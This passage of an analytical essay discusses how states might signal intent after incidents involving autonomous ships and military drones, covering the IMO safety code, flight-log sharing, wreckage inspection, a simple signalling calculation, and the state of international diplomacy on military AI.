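Civilian shipping has moved faster than navies to set rules for autonomous ships. IMO (2026), the UN's shipping agency, announced its first global safety code for them in May. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, but it is voluntary and doesn't apply to warships, according to Friedman's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that a mandatory version should come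 into force in January 2032.

CHIRP, a British programme that collects confidential safety reports, tells mariners that even uncrewed vessels should respond to radio calls. But The Maritime Executive's *IMO passes non-mandatory safety code for autonomous ships* explains that most autonomous navigation systems can't yet interpret a spoken hail, and that the code doesn't require them to. If an uncrewed merchant ship doesn't answer a captain's call, its silence is therefore poor evidence of hostile intent.

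### Sharing logs and examining wreckage

After an incident, the owner could release the craft's flight log. A complete log could show whether an operator sent a command, which rule the software applied and when the satellite signal failed, which might be enough to distinguish between all three explanations.

Korean Air Lines Flight 007 shows that a recording can settle a dispute about intent, but that this can take years. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down the airliner after it strayed deep into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Moscow said the plane had been on a spying mission. Soviet divers recovered the flight recorders within weeks, but the government hid them for nine years. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Russia handed over the tapes to the UN's civil aviation agency, which concluded that the plane had strayed by mistake because the crew had not noticed that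 the autopilot was in the wrong mode.

A military drone is a harder case because its owner can edit the log before releasing it, or release only the harmless parts. A rival can also learn from the log how the drone navigates and what kind of jamming defeats it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that when a drone flies through jamming without contact with its operators, nobody may be able to verify afterwards what it detected or targeted.

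A neutral laboratory could examine the wreckage, which is harder to alter than a digital file, but only if the owner agreed or had no say. Under the 2014 US-China memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military craft without explicit consent. This protects secrets, but it also lets an owner keep the best evidence out of an investigation. Wreckage may also fail to show whether the owner intended what happened. American officials said that debris from the Chinese balloon contained surveillance equipment, but some of them also thought that winds had pushed the balloon away from its planned route, so it could have been a spy balloon that went off course by accident.

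Opening a wreck to inspectors is a believable signal only if a liar would lose more by it than an honest state would. Suppose that being believed is worth 10 to either state and that the secrets in the wreck are worth 6. An honest state gains 10 − 6 = 4 by letting inspectors in. If inspectors would catch a liar half the time, and it would lose 20 when caught, it can expect 5 − 6 − 10 = −11, so it refuses.

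But if the secrets are worth 12, the honest state loses 2 by opening the wreck, so it refuses too, and the rival learns nothing from a refusal. This is probably usual for advanced weapons, so third-party examination is most promising for cheap drones, whose parts are often commercial and whose secrets are worth little. Apologizing or dismissing officers, as India did after its stray missile, reveals no secrets, but a determined liar can imitate it more easily.

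These measures don't help with a government that wants its rival to be unsure. If Shugart is right about China, clearly explaining each close encounter would remove the uncertainty it wants. The United States also uses ambiguity. One expert told Shugart that a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed craft might conflict with the Pentagon's policy of not discussing which ships carry them. Such governments may still agree to report faults, because faults send signals that nobody intended, but they will probably resist explaining their rules.

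### Where the diplomacy stands

By spring 2026 the Autonomous Incidents Agreement was still a proposal. Horowitz describes it as a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning, which could build on US-China talks about incidents at sea. Russia Matters' *Ground Rules for the Age of AI Warfare* summarises an argument for acting soon: the technology is now good enough for military use, but governments can still shape their future systems because they have not yet decided what those will look like.

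The United States introduced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in The Hague in February 2023, and Horowitz counts sixty countries that have endorsed it. The declaration isn't binding, but it asks states to test their systems and to be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways, which should reduce faults. It doesn't require them to tell a rival when a fault happens. China and Russia had not endorsed it by the end of 2024, though Biden and Xi agreed in November of that year that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

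The Geneva review conference of November 2026 dealt with a different problem, machines that kill without human control. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit such machines, but the conference produced two more years of talks instead of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set a 2026 deadline for starting negotiations, which the conference missed. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that others would view it less favorably.

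A treaty of that kind could still reduce misreading indirectly. If it required a person to approve every attack, an attack by a machine would be better evidence that somebody had ordered it, at least while states obeyed the treaty. The experts' draft before the conference covered human control before and during a weapon's deployment. But as Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out, once jamming cuts a drone off from its operators, only the instructions people gave it before launch still apply. To learn those instructions, another government would have to ask the drone's owner or find the wreckage.
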